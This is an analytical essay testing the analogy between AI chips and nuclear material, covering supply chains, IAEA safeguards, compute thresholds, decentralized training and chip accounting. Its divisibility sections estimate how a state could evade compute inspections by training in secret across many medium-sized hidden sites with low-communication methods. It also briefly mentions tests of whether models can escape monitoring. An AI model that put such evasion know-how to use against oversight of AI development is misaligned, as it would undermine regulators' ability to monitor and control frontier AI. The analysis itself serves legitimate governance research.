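# Divisibility, remote access and fast depreciation: where the comparison of AI chips with nuclear material fails

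## Why AI chips are compared with nuclear material

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors designed for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence. Companies normally install them by the thousand in data centres. Their computing power, or compute, is used both for training, which produces an AI model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for its users. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since 2022, and some researchers and company heads want governments to go further and control chips much as they control uranium and plutonium. They usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, have both cited the agency as an example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation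 Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay that argues against the idea.

People compare AI chips with nuclear material because their production chains are similar. Each relies on an industrial step that few can manage to turn raw materials into something with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Critics answer that people can split compute into small lots and pool it again, rent it across borders and copy what it produces, and that the hardware loses its value within years.

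### From ore to fuel or a bomb

Miners dig up uranium ore, and a mill refines it into a powder called yellowcake. Nearly all of the uranium in yellowcake is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can, but most power reactors and all uranium bombs need a higher share. Enrichment plants raise that share by turning the yellowcake into a gas and feeding it through centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates the two only slightly, so operators pipe hundreds or thousands of them together. Uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 is fuel for a power station, and at about 90 per cent it is bomb material. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both, so an operator making fuel can reach bomb material mostly by continuing to enrich it.

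A state can also make a bomb from plutonium-239, which forms in a reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. To extract it, the state has to reprocess the spent fuel, which means dissolving the fuel and separating the plutonium chemically.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) draws a hard line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology. A country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel, and the paper claims that neither process has a peaceful purpose. That claim is too strong, since France reprocesses spent fuel to make new reactor fuel and some research reactors still use highly enriched uranium. But the distinction is clear enough to base policy on. According to the paper, the United States pursues nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which would receive fuel for light-water reactors and forgo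 enrichment.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes how national authorities and the IAEA monitor the uranium supply chain. They track mines, yellowcake, enrichment plants and enriched uranium, using export controls, inspections, remote monitoring and serial numbers. Much of the work is recording who made what and where it went. Enrichment plants get particular attention because their capacity largely determines a country's breakout time, the shortest time in which it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

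### From chip factory to model weights

Dwarkesh Patel outlined the supply chain for AI chips in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast interview with the man who then ran Nvidia. Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. TSMC makes the processors and packages them with fast memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and another firm in Taiwan assembles the result into racks. TSMC depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Nvidia has competition, and Patel reckoned that two of the three best models of the time had been trained on Google's own chips, called TPUs.

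The racks go to a data centre, where the operator wires thousands of chips into a cluster that draws a great deal of electricity. An AI developer chooses a model's structure and trains it there on vast amounts of data, much of it from the internet. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The developer then refines the model, for instance with feedback from people, and puts it to use. Running one copy takes far less compute than training did, though a popular model runs in many copies at once. The end product is a file containing the weights, without which nobody can run the model.

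Sastry and colleagues single out chips as the one ingredient of AI that a government can control. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. A building that holds thousands of chips and the power supply they need is hard to hide. Officials can measure and report computing power. Several steps of the supply chain depend on only a handful of companies, so a rule that binds those companies also restricts nearly everyone downstream.

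### The mapping and its authors' caveats

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues set the two chains side by side.

| | Nuclear chain | AI chain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Uranium ore | Materials for chipmaking |
| First process | Mining | Fabrication |
| Intermediate good | Yellowcake | AI chips |
| Second process | Enrichment | Training |
| Product | Low-enriched or highly enriched uranium | A model below or above some level of capability |

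They compare AI chips with nuclear material because both have long, difficult and expensive supply chains that outsiders can potentially monitor. The quality of both can also be measured, by level of enrichment for uranium and operations per watt for chips. They find the record of nuclear control encouraging, since few states have acquired nuclear weapons and nearly 80 years have passed without an act of nuclear terrorism. They give the nuclear regime "some credit" for this, while noting that North Korea got its bomb partly through illegal supply networks. It is hard to say how much credit the regime deserves, because deterrence, alliances and the difficulty of the engineering must also account for some of the record.

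The table's weakest comparison is between chips and yellowcake, and it is largely retracted in a footnote in the same appendix. Yellowcake goes into an enrichment plant and becomes the product, whereas chips process data to produce a model and do not become part of it. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

Nuclear controls cover both material and machinery. Inspectors weigh and account for material, while supplier states restrict sales of centrifuges and their parts. If an AI chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, the closer precedent is the control of machinery, and nothing in AI corresponds to the uranium, because nobody can ration data the way governments ration fissile material. Sastry and colleagues draw one of their more hopeful comparisons from machinery. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose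 members are exporting states, controls a list of dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making an AI chip depend on a single manufacturer.

Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, which helps border officials find them and helps inspectors confirm that a sample is what its owner declared. Chips give off none, so a radiation detector can't distinguish a crate of them from a crate of ordinary goods. Released model weights also have no clear nuclear parallel. Bomb designs can leak too, but a would-be nuclear state that has one still lacks the material and the skill to build the bomb. A moderately skilled person who downloads a model's weights can use the model without training it, and training is the step that takes the most chips.

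Sastry and colleagues also warn against treating nuclear history as the result of a plan. States built the nuclear regime piecemeal over decades, usually after a crisis, and they still disagree about it.

### The quarrel over selling chips to China

Those caveats were mostly missing when the comparison reached the wider public in January 2026. President Trump was easing a ban on advanced chip exports so that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to China. In an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the decision crazy and said, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

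Amodei explained his view more fully on a panel with Hassabis, according to a transcript published by the World Economic Forum. He said he could follow the argument for spreading American equipment around the world if the technology were something like telecoms. But he thought AI was too significant for that, and he likened the trade-off to arming North Korea because Boeing would earn some profit on the casings. His underlying worry was time, because he expected AI to outdo people at everything within a year or two. He wished he had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected, but he saw no way to slow down while adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, with no enforceable agreement. If the chips were withheld, he said, the race would be between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he was confident that he and Hassabis could work that out.

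Amodei compared chips with finished bombs to convey how grave the decision was, so his remark had little to do with ore, enrichment or inspection. A person can agree that the decision was grave without believing that chips behave like uranium. Amodei was also rebuking a backer. According to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans two months earlier to invest a combined total of up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

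Patel put the Boeing line to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, in the April interview. (Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, according to an Nvidia announcement that day.) Patel said he was playing devil's advocate, and he used Anthropic's Mythos Preview as his example. Anthropic had just announced the model, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and was withholding it from the public while companies patched them. Patel asked what would happen if a Chinese laboratory with more chips had built such a model first and could run a million copies of it instead of a thousand.

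Huang called comparisons of this kind "lunacy". Patel then offered a milder one, saying that compute, like enriched uranium, has good and bad uses, and that America does not want to send enriched uranium abroad. Huang called this "a lousy analogy". When Patel returned to it later in the interview, Huang explained, "it's a chip that they can make themselves."

Patel was wrong about nuclear exports. The United States and other suppliers do send enriched uranium to other countries as reactor fuel, and the arrangements that Klyman and Piliero describe exist for that purpose. Nuclear control is largely a system for selling things under conditions. Taking the analogy seriously would have meant asking Huang which conditions should attach to a chip sale, but neither he nor Patel raised that question.

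Huang supported his objection by arguing that China already had plenty of chips, that its cheap and abundant energy let it make up for weaker, older chips by using more of them, and that clever algorithms mattered more than hardware. Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth of the computing power available in the United States, and quoted Chinese developers who called compute their bottleneck. He also pointed out the tension between Huang's claims that Chinese firms would manage just as well without Nvidia and that they wanted Nvidia's chips because those chips were better. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei had said at Davos that America was "many years ahead" in chipmaking. The underlying disagreement is about how many good chips China can make and how soon, a factual question that the comparison with uranium cannot settle.

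Huang accused Patel of believing that any sale at all would lose everything. Patel conceded that he had no threshold in mind, which bears directly on the comparison with nuclear material. He said any extra compute helps a little, because it trains a somewhat better model or runs more copies of it. Huang replied that the same logic would justify restricting memory chips or electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict the tools for making the most advanced memory.

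Huang criticised the comparison again in a talk at Stanford, which Tom's Hardware reported in May. He said that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommends them to his own family, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". This is a fair reply to Amodei's wording, but it doesn't address the proposals for nuclear-style control. Most of those billion people must own gaming hardware, whereas Sastry and colleagues confine their proposals to high-end data-centre chips and would leave small-scale computing unrestricted.

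### Three objections of principle

The AI Frontiers essay, from June 2025, makes a more careful case against the analogy than Huang did, and makes it on three grounds.

One difference is how general the technology is. Nuclear technology has a single overriding geopolitical use, the bomb, and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in nearly every trade, most of them commercial, and according to the essay it is not a weapon. Klyman and Piliero make a related point about inspection. Enriching uranium towards 90 per cent reveals an intent to build a weapon, but an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and an inspector could not tell which from the machine's settings.

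Another is excludability, the degree to which others can be kept from having a thing. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that test. Among the inputs to AI, chips come closest, because so much of the trade runs through TSMC, ASML and Nvidia. But the essay describes that concentration as temporary, because smugglers already move large numbers of chips into China, Chinese firms have every incentive to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Huang made a similar point in his remark about a chip they can make themselves.

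The contrast is less sharp than the essay suggests. The essay describes nuclear technology as dependent on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, yet uranium ore is found on every inhabited continent. The scarce part is enrichment, an industrial skill that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all acquired against the wishes of the supplier states. Nuclear export controls also gained a lot of time, and whether chip controls can gain as much is an open question about engineering and money.

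The essay's remaining argument is that AI's strategic value increases by degrees, while a nuclear weapon's depends mainly on whether a country has one at all. Even a crude, old bomb changes how every other state treats its owner. AI is more like aircraft carriers or electricity, in that a better or larger supply gives more advantage but no single acquisition is decisive. The essay allows one possible exception, a superintelligent system that gives its first owner a lasting lead, but treats this as speculative. Patel's earlier remark about marginal compute described AI in much the same way, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that every chip is worth withholding because every chip helps.

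AI Frontiers suggests that governments borrow instead from aviation, drug regulation and the law of the sea, where rules cover the safe use of things many countries already have.

### What the analogy has to do

Whether these objections defeat the comparison depends on its purpose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The review finds that many of these works use the analogy in ways that need only a loose resemblance.

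Some writers borrow concepts from nuclear history. One group based "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects, on the theory of mutual assured destruction. Others look for warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, on one reading because the plan would have locked in the American lead, and an AI treaty that locked in the lead of today's leaders could be rejected for the same reason. Still others use the history to make bold ideas respectable, since statesmen of the 1940s seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work. Hatz observes that when the history is used as a warning, the lesson often comes from the differences between the two fields.

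This finding is sensible, but the way Hatz chose the works limits it. The review included only studies that explicitly drew on the nuclear case and made recommendations about AI, so it would mostly miss people who had considered the comparison and dropped it. The 43 works are therefore good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but weaker evidence that using it helps.

Hatz also identifies one use of comparisons that does require close similarity, namely taking a policy from one field and applying it in another. Controlling chips as the world controls uranium would be such a transfer. Anyone who wants to license, count and inspect chips because those measures worked for fissile material has to show that the two goods are alike in the respects that made the measures work.

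### The argument in four premises

Nobody in this debate lists those respects, but they are fairly easy to reconstruct from nuclear practice and from Sastry and colleagues' case for chips. The argument depends on four premises.

1. Doing serious harm takes a large quantity of the controlled good, and inspectors can count that quantity.
2. Anyone who wants to use the good has to possess it.
3. What comes out of the process stays physical, so inspectors can trace it.
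4. The controlled goods keep their importance for decades.

If all four premises hold, an authority that knows where the goods are also knows roughly who could do the harm, and can act before they do it. Each premise has a familiar counterpart in the nuclear case. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the amount of material from which it cannot rule out a bomb. A bomb-maker must physically possess the uranium. Enriched uranium is a metal or compound kept in containers, and the IAEA tracks it from plant to plant through records and inspections. Uranium-235 decays so slowly that a stockpile from the 1960s is as dangerous now as it was then.

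Each of the four differences between chips and nuclear material challenges one premise of the comparison. Divisibility challenges the premise about quantity. If compute has no critical mass, and a developer can spread a project over many small sites or collect chips in lots too small to notice, an inspector has no set quantity at which to raise the alarm. AI Frontiers' point about continuous value supports the same conclusion.

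Remote access casts doubt on the premise about possession. A company in one country can rent chips in another and train a model over the network, without owning any chips or sending anything but data across a border. Even an accurate register of chip owners might therefore not show who was using the chips.

The premise about the product is hard to maintain because model weights are a file. Even if every chip in a data centre stays where its licence requires, someone can take a copy of the weights out over a network or on a drive, and the copy works as well as the original. Of the critics' objections, this one needs the least argument, because Sastry and colleagues raised the problem themselves.

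Depreciation is relevant to the last premise because Nvidia and its competitors release faster chips every year or two. A register started today would soon consist largely of hardware that the leading developers had moved on from. This could make control harder or easier, since smuggled chips become outdated too.

Two of the objections raised earlier do not concern any of the four premises. Huang claims that China can make its own chips, and so disputes that the controlling states hold the supply. The generality objection is that a government may be unwilling to impose a control that also falls on hospitals, banks and universities. Either objection could defeat a scheme to control chips even if chips behaved exactly like uranium.

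## Divisibility: whether computing power has a critical mass

Critics who call compute divisible may mean that an owner can buy ten thousand chips in a hundred small orders, that a developer can train one model on chips in different cities, or that a developer can run a few chips for years instead of many for a month. Any of these would cause problems for an inspector who relies on finding a large quantity of chips in one building. Small orders do not distinguish chips from uranium, because a thief can take uranium in small amounts too. Uranium differs from compute in having a physical threshold below which it cannot produce an explosion, however skilled or patient the builder is.

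### Uranium in small amounts

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines "protracted diversion" as removing small amounts of declared nuclear material that add up to a significant quantity over one accounting period. In an "abrupt diversion", someone takes that much in a single action. Inspectors look for protracted diversion by comparing how much material a plant ought to hold with how much they measure there. The glossary also lists ways an operator can deceive them, such as overstating how much material went to waste, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have left.

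A smuggler who moves chips in small lots is therefore using a tactic that nuclear inspectors already plan for. A state can also ask the IAEA to exempt gram quantities of fissile material inside instruments, much as Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing.

The IAEA sets the significant quantity, its threshold for a possible bomb, at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which it defines as uranium containing at least 20 per cent uranium-235. The threshold for less enriched uranium is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 (or ten tonnes of natural uranium), which is higher because someone would still have to enrich it. The agency also estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into metal bomb parts, and three to twelve months to do so from low-enriched uranium. Inspectors use both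 the quantities and the times to decide how often to visit.

A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, which is different from a significant quantity. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split others, but some neutrons escape through the surface, and a small lump has a lot of surface for its size. Below a certain mass, too many escape and the reaction dies out. The European Nuclear Society's *Critical mass* gives 46.7 kilograms for a bare metal sphere of uranium-235 and 10 kilograms for plutonium-239. Surrounding the sphere with steel, which reflects some neutrons back, lowers those figures to 16.8 and 4.5 kilograms.

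So even the physical threshold depends on the bomb's design, and the IAEA's figures add an allowance for material lost in manufacturing. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common belief that these figures are the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. Critics cited in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* want the IAEA to divide its values for bomb-usable material by about eight, which would put plutonium at one kilogram. Moore says the agency has not changed its figures because halving the one for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often. The agency is short of money, so member states treat any change as a political matter.

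The 25-kilogram figure thus partly reflects budgets, but it also has a physical basis. Twenty-five people who each hold a kilogram of uranium-235 can't make a bomb until someone brings the metal together in one place. Waiting doesn't help them either, because the amount they hold doesn't grow over time.

This contrast is less clear if a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, as Sastry and colleagues suggest in their footnote. Like a small group of chips, a small enrichment plant that runs for years can produce as much as a large one that runs for months. Nuclear inspectors still have an advantage, because physicists can say roughly how many kilograms of enriched material are dangerous, while nobody has a comparable figure for the number of operations used in training.

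### Trading chips for time

The arithmetic of training is simple:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision developers often use for training. Real training runs achieve less because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of the peak, one H100 performs about 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, a figure American rulemakers have also used as a threshold, would take about 8,000 chip-years. The developer could use more chips for less time or fewer chips for longer.

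| H100s working together | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 years |
| 10,000 | about 10 months |
| 100,000 | about 1 month |
| 300,000 | about 10 days |

The last row corresponds to Anthropic's New Carlisle site. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, put the site at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a measure that counts chips of various makes as an equivalent number of H100s. That was less than 2 per cent of a world stock of about 15.7 million. Someone willing to wait 100 days would need about 29,000 chips, or roughly 0.2 per cent of that stock.

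Trading chips for time has limits at both ends. Nobody would sensibly run a thousand chips for eight years, because better chips and methods would overtake the project long before it finished. Adding chips also eventually stops saving time. In Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimate that runs above 2 × 10^28 operations cannot finish efficiently within three months on present technology. Past that size, moving data takes longer than calculating with it. On the assumptions used above, a run of that size would occupy more than six million H100s, so a developer who wants 10^26 operations can still choose from a wide range of chip counts.

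In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as alarming because many proposed treaties assume that inspectors can watch every cluster big enough to matter. If good models need fewer chips than people thought, smaller clusters matter too, and there are many more of them. The post also points to a clarification on social media that the operation count covers the later stages of training as well as the first.

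Vladimir Nesov pointed out on the forum that the word "most" in Kaplan's statement leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more compute. As an outsider, he guessed that Claude Fable 5, from the company's most capable public line, used 3 × 10^26 operations, or about three months on 100,000 H100s. His larger point was that the bad news for inspectors depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which Kaplan's statement does not settle.

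The 10^26 figure also understates what it takes to join the leaders. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations on H100s cost about $210 million, or 2 per cent of that. The rest must go on serving customers, larger runs and the many experiments from which researchers learn how to train a model well. A newcomer with 29,000 chips and none of that knowledge would get a worse model from the same number of operations. A newcomer who had obtained the methods would not have to pay for those experiments, and in that case backslashN's worry seems to me fully justified.

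### Why chips work better under one roof

Splitting the work between places is harder than splitting it over time. In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work through different portions of the data. Each group calculates how every weight should change, and the groups must exchange and combine these changes before any of them can start on the next portion. Each set of changes is about as large as the model.

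Inside a data centre, short and very fast cables carry that traffic. Home internet connections would be far too slow. Epoch AI considers training a model like DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, over connections that upload 60 million bits per second. A single exchange would take about eight days, and training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last around 5,000 years.

Training across distant sites is limited by delay as well as by bandwidth, the amount of data a line carries per second. Light takes about ten milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back through glass fibre, and laying more fibres does not shorten that time. When developers divide a large model between chips, one chip cannot begin its part of a calculation until another has sent its result, so a delay of milliseconds leaves expensive hardware idle. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy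 nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second. Because all the machines wait for the slowest one, a single bad connection or failed machine holds up the whole run.

Some proposals for control rely on training's need for heavy traffic between chips. Sastry and colleagues list physical limits on networking between chips as one possible enforcement tool. These limits would cap the compute that any one training run could use, but only as long as training still needs that much traffic.

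### Training with less communication

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which needs far less. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, a way of training on data that has to stay on people's own devices. It works in rounds:

1. Each site receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.
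2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 100 or 500.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the round began and sends only that difference.
4. The system averages the differences, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the result out for the next round.

Sites that wait 500 steps between exchanges communicate about 500 times less often, and Douillard and colleagues found that this caused only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of sites, because copies that train alone drift apart and averaging them produces a compromise. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. It extends that trend to 10,000 sites and estimates that a developer would need about six times as many operations for the same result.

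Engineers can reduce communication further by sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges different parts of the model in turn while training continues, so the chips don't have to wait. Combined with 4-bit numbers, it reduces the bandwidth a run needs about a hundredfold compared with ordinary training. Later research includes *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) and, on the cables, *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026).

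A cap on networking would therefore hurt an honest developer who trains in the ordinary way more than it would hurt an evader who had switched to DiLoCo.

### Large firms, volunteers and hidden sites

The implications for inspectors depend on who distributes the training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that train over the internet with nobody in charge.

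The companies want to split training across sites to get enough electricity. Transformer notes that it is hard to find five gigawatts in one place, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they resort to that. If they do, an inspector would have to watch a dozen enormous buildings with known owners and dedicated cables between them. That is more work than watching one building, but control would still be possible.

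Volunteers who train a model together over the internet would be much harder to monitor, but their training runs are far smaller than those of leading developers. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these runs to train a model from scratch had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousand times less than its estimate for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. One of them, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion weights. Its contributors trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging results. The finished model scored about as well as a small Chinese coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which had used a similar amount of compute.

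The networks were also small. The largest active one that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, performed 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take three and a half years. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform as many in about four days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its 8-bit training speed.

However, training over the internet has been growing about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If that pace held through 2026, the largest internet run would now be near 10^25 operations, and one of 10^26 would follow in the second half of 2027. Whether this growth can continue depends on how many chips such projects attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses some $30 billion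 of equipment, and the same money spent on AI would buy a site capable of a 3 × 10^27 run. Epoch AI thinks the growth could last another three to six years but doubts that internet projects will catch up with frontier training this decade.

That forecast compares internet projects with the leaders, who keep advancing. Kaplan's disclosure suggests a closer target, because an internet project could match the operation count of most 2026 Claude models while remaining far behind the largest runs. It would still lose some efficiency by using DiLoCo, and it would lack Anthropic's methods.

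Developers can already spread one stage of training, reinforcement learning, across many separate machines. This stage follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training favours whatever worked. Separate machines can produce the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they need little contact with one another. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 gathered attempts from more than 800 machines this way, and those machines used four times as much compute as the ones updating the weights. The more a model's ability comes from this stage, the less its developer needs to keep all the machines in one building.

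The hardest case for an inspector would be a government, or a company with a government's help, secretly running a moderate number of medium-sized sites. As a rough estimate from the figures above, each of twelve sites would need about 4,000 H100s for the group to do the equivalent of a 10^26 run in 100 days, if the penalty for splitting the work is about 1.6, in line with Epoch AI's trend. With cooling, such a site might draw six megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that China could conceal even very large clusters by placing them at energy-hungry sites such as aluminium smelters, and says that it is reportedly already training models across several data centres.

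The estimate is optimistic for the evader, since engineers have not tested many of these techniques at scale or in combination. But it shows that an inspector who looks only for giant buildings could miss a serious project, and would have to notice nearly 50,000 missing chips to catch this one.

### Continuous or binary value

A little uranium is worthless to a bomb-maker. An essay in AI Frontiers argues that a little compute is still worth something, because AI's value rises gradually while a bomb's is all or nothing. As evidence for the claim about bombs, the essay cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. If small amounts of compute were worthless too, divisibility would matter less.

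The example proves less than the essay claims. Iran had no bomb when the strikes came. Its enemies attacked because it was getting closer to one, so partial progress towards a weapon already mattered a great deal strategically. A first bomb is still a bigger step than any single purchase of chips, but states react before a rival has built one.

Harithas applied the phrase "critical mass" to AI chips. He forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that these totals were irrelevant because China needed only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. He put that number at about 100,000 at the time of writing, rising to 300,000 to 500,000 and then to millions by 2030.

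This is a useful correction to comparisons of national totals, but the term "critical mass" is misleading. Harithas is describing the computing power needed to compete with the leader, which rises as the leader gets more. The critical mass of uranium does not rise when a rival enriches more. A country that falls short in computing power also still gets a weaker model or fewer copies of a good one. You's figures do support the claim that scale still concentrates work at the frontier. Anthropic's compute spending has risen from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate near $40 billion, which few organisations can pay, whatever the minimum for a respectable model.

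A better argument for thresholds starts from what models can do. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds in about one attempt in 200. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds in three attempts out of five. A smooth improvement in the underlying skill has taken the attack from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not. Patel's example of Mythos Preview, which found thousands of software flaws, supports the same argument. Whether a rival's model has passed such a threshold matters a great deal to a government whose networks are exposed.

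Such lines are hard to set by counting operations, though. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than the same company's o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. The companies measured prediction on different data and the test settings varied, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but they show that two models from similar pretraining can differ in what they can do. A limit on large training runs would also miss the specialised models that Sastry and colleagues describe, which need little compute but could still be dangerous, for instance in military use.

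AI companies have been looking for a threshold comparable to critical mass. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Kaplan most wants to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, which is probably the best candidate for a real threshold. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's alternative would test what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring and how much of the work of building new systems they perform. Because these are all measurements of models, inspectors could use chip counts to decide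 which developers to examine, but not to determine whether a developer had crossed the threshold.

A regulator who still sets a limit on computing operations will have to keep changing it. The IAEA's significant quantities, by contrast, have not changed since 1980, according to the physicist Ed Lyman, whom Moore quotes. If the limit is meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as training methods improve, and it then covers more and more ordinary users. If it is meant to catch only the leading developers, it has to rise as they spend more, and it then lets through models that would have caused alarm a few years earlier.

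## Counting chips and counting nuclear material

A limit on chips or uranium is only useful if inspectors can tell how much people hold. Much nuclear material is powder, gas or liquid, which inspectors have to measure rather than count, and at one large plant the measurement error can exceed a bomb's worth of plutonium. Chips are separate objects that come from a few factories, and the main obstacle to counting them is that no authority keeps the records. This weakens the common objection that inspectors can account for nuclear material but not for chips.

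### Items and bulk material

At most power reactors, IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material by counting items. Each fuel assembly, a bundle of metal rods filled with uranium pellets, has a serial number. Inspectors count the assemblies to see whether any are missing, compare the serial numbers with the operator's records, and test some of the assemblies to make sure they are not dummies. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

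Warheads are items too, but the IAEA does not count them because the nuclear-armed states keep their weapons outside its inspections. The United States and Russia counted some of each other's warheads under New START, which expired in February 2026. Inspectors could visit a base and check how many warheads a particular missile carried. But the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the count depended partly on a convention.

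Enrichment plants, fuel factories and reprocessing plants handle material in bulk. Staff weigh containers, take samples and analyse how much uranium or plutonium the samples contain. At the end of an accounting period, usually about a year, they measure everything on site and calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, the result would be zero, but it almost never is. Scales and chemical analyses have small errors. Powder settles in filters, solution clings to the inside of pipes, and some material leaves in waste that is hard to measure. A positive result therefore doesn't prove theft, and a result near zero doesn't rule it out, because measurement errors can hide a small theft.

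Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai shows how large the gap can become. In January 2003 the government disclosed that the plant had 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected, or about 25 significant quantities. This was about 3 per cent of the 6,890 kilograms it should have separated since 1977. Officials reviewed the records and attributed most of the gap to plutonium in waste and to radioactive decay. By April they had reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms, which was still enough for seven bombs. Neither Japan nor the IAEA reported any sign of theft.

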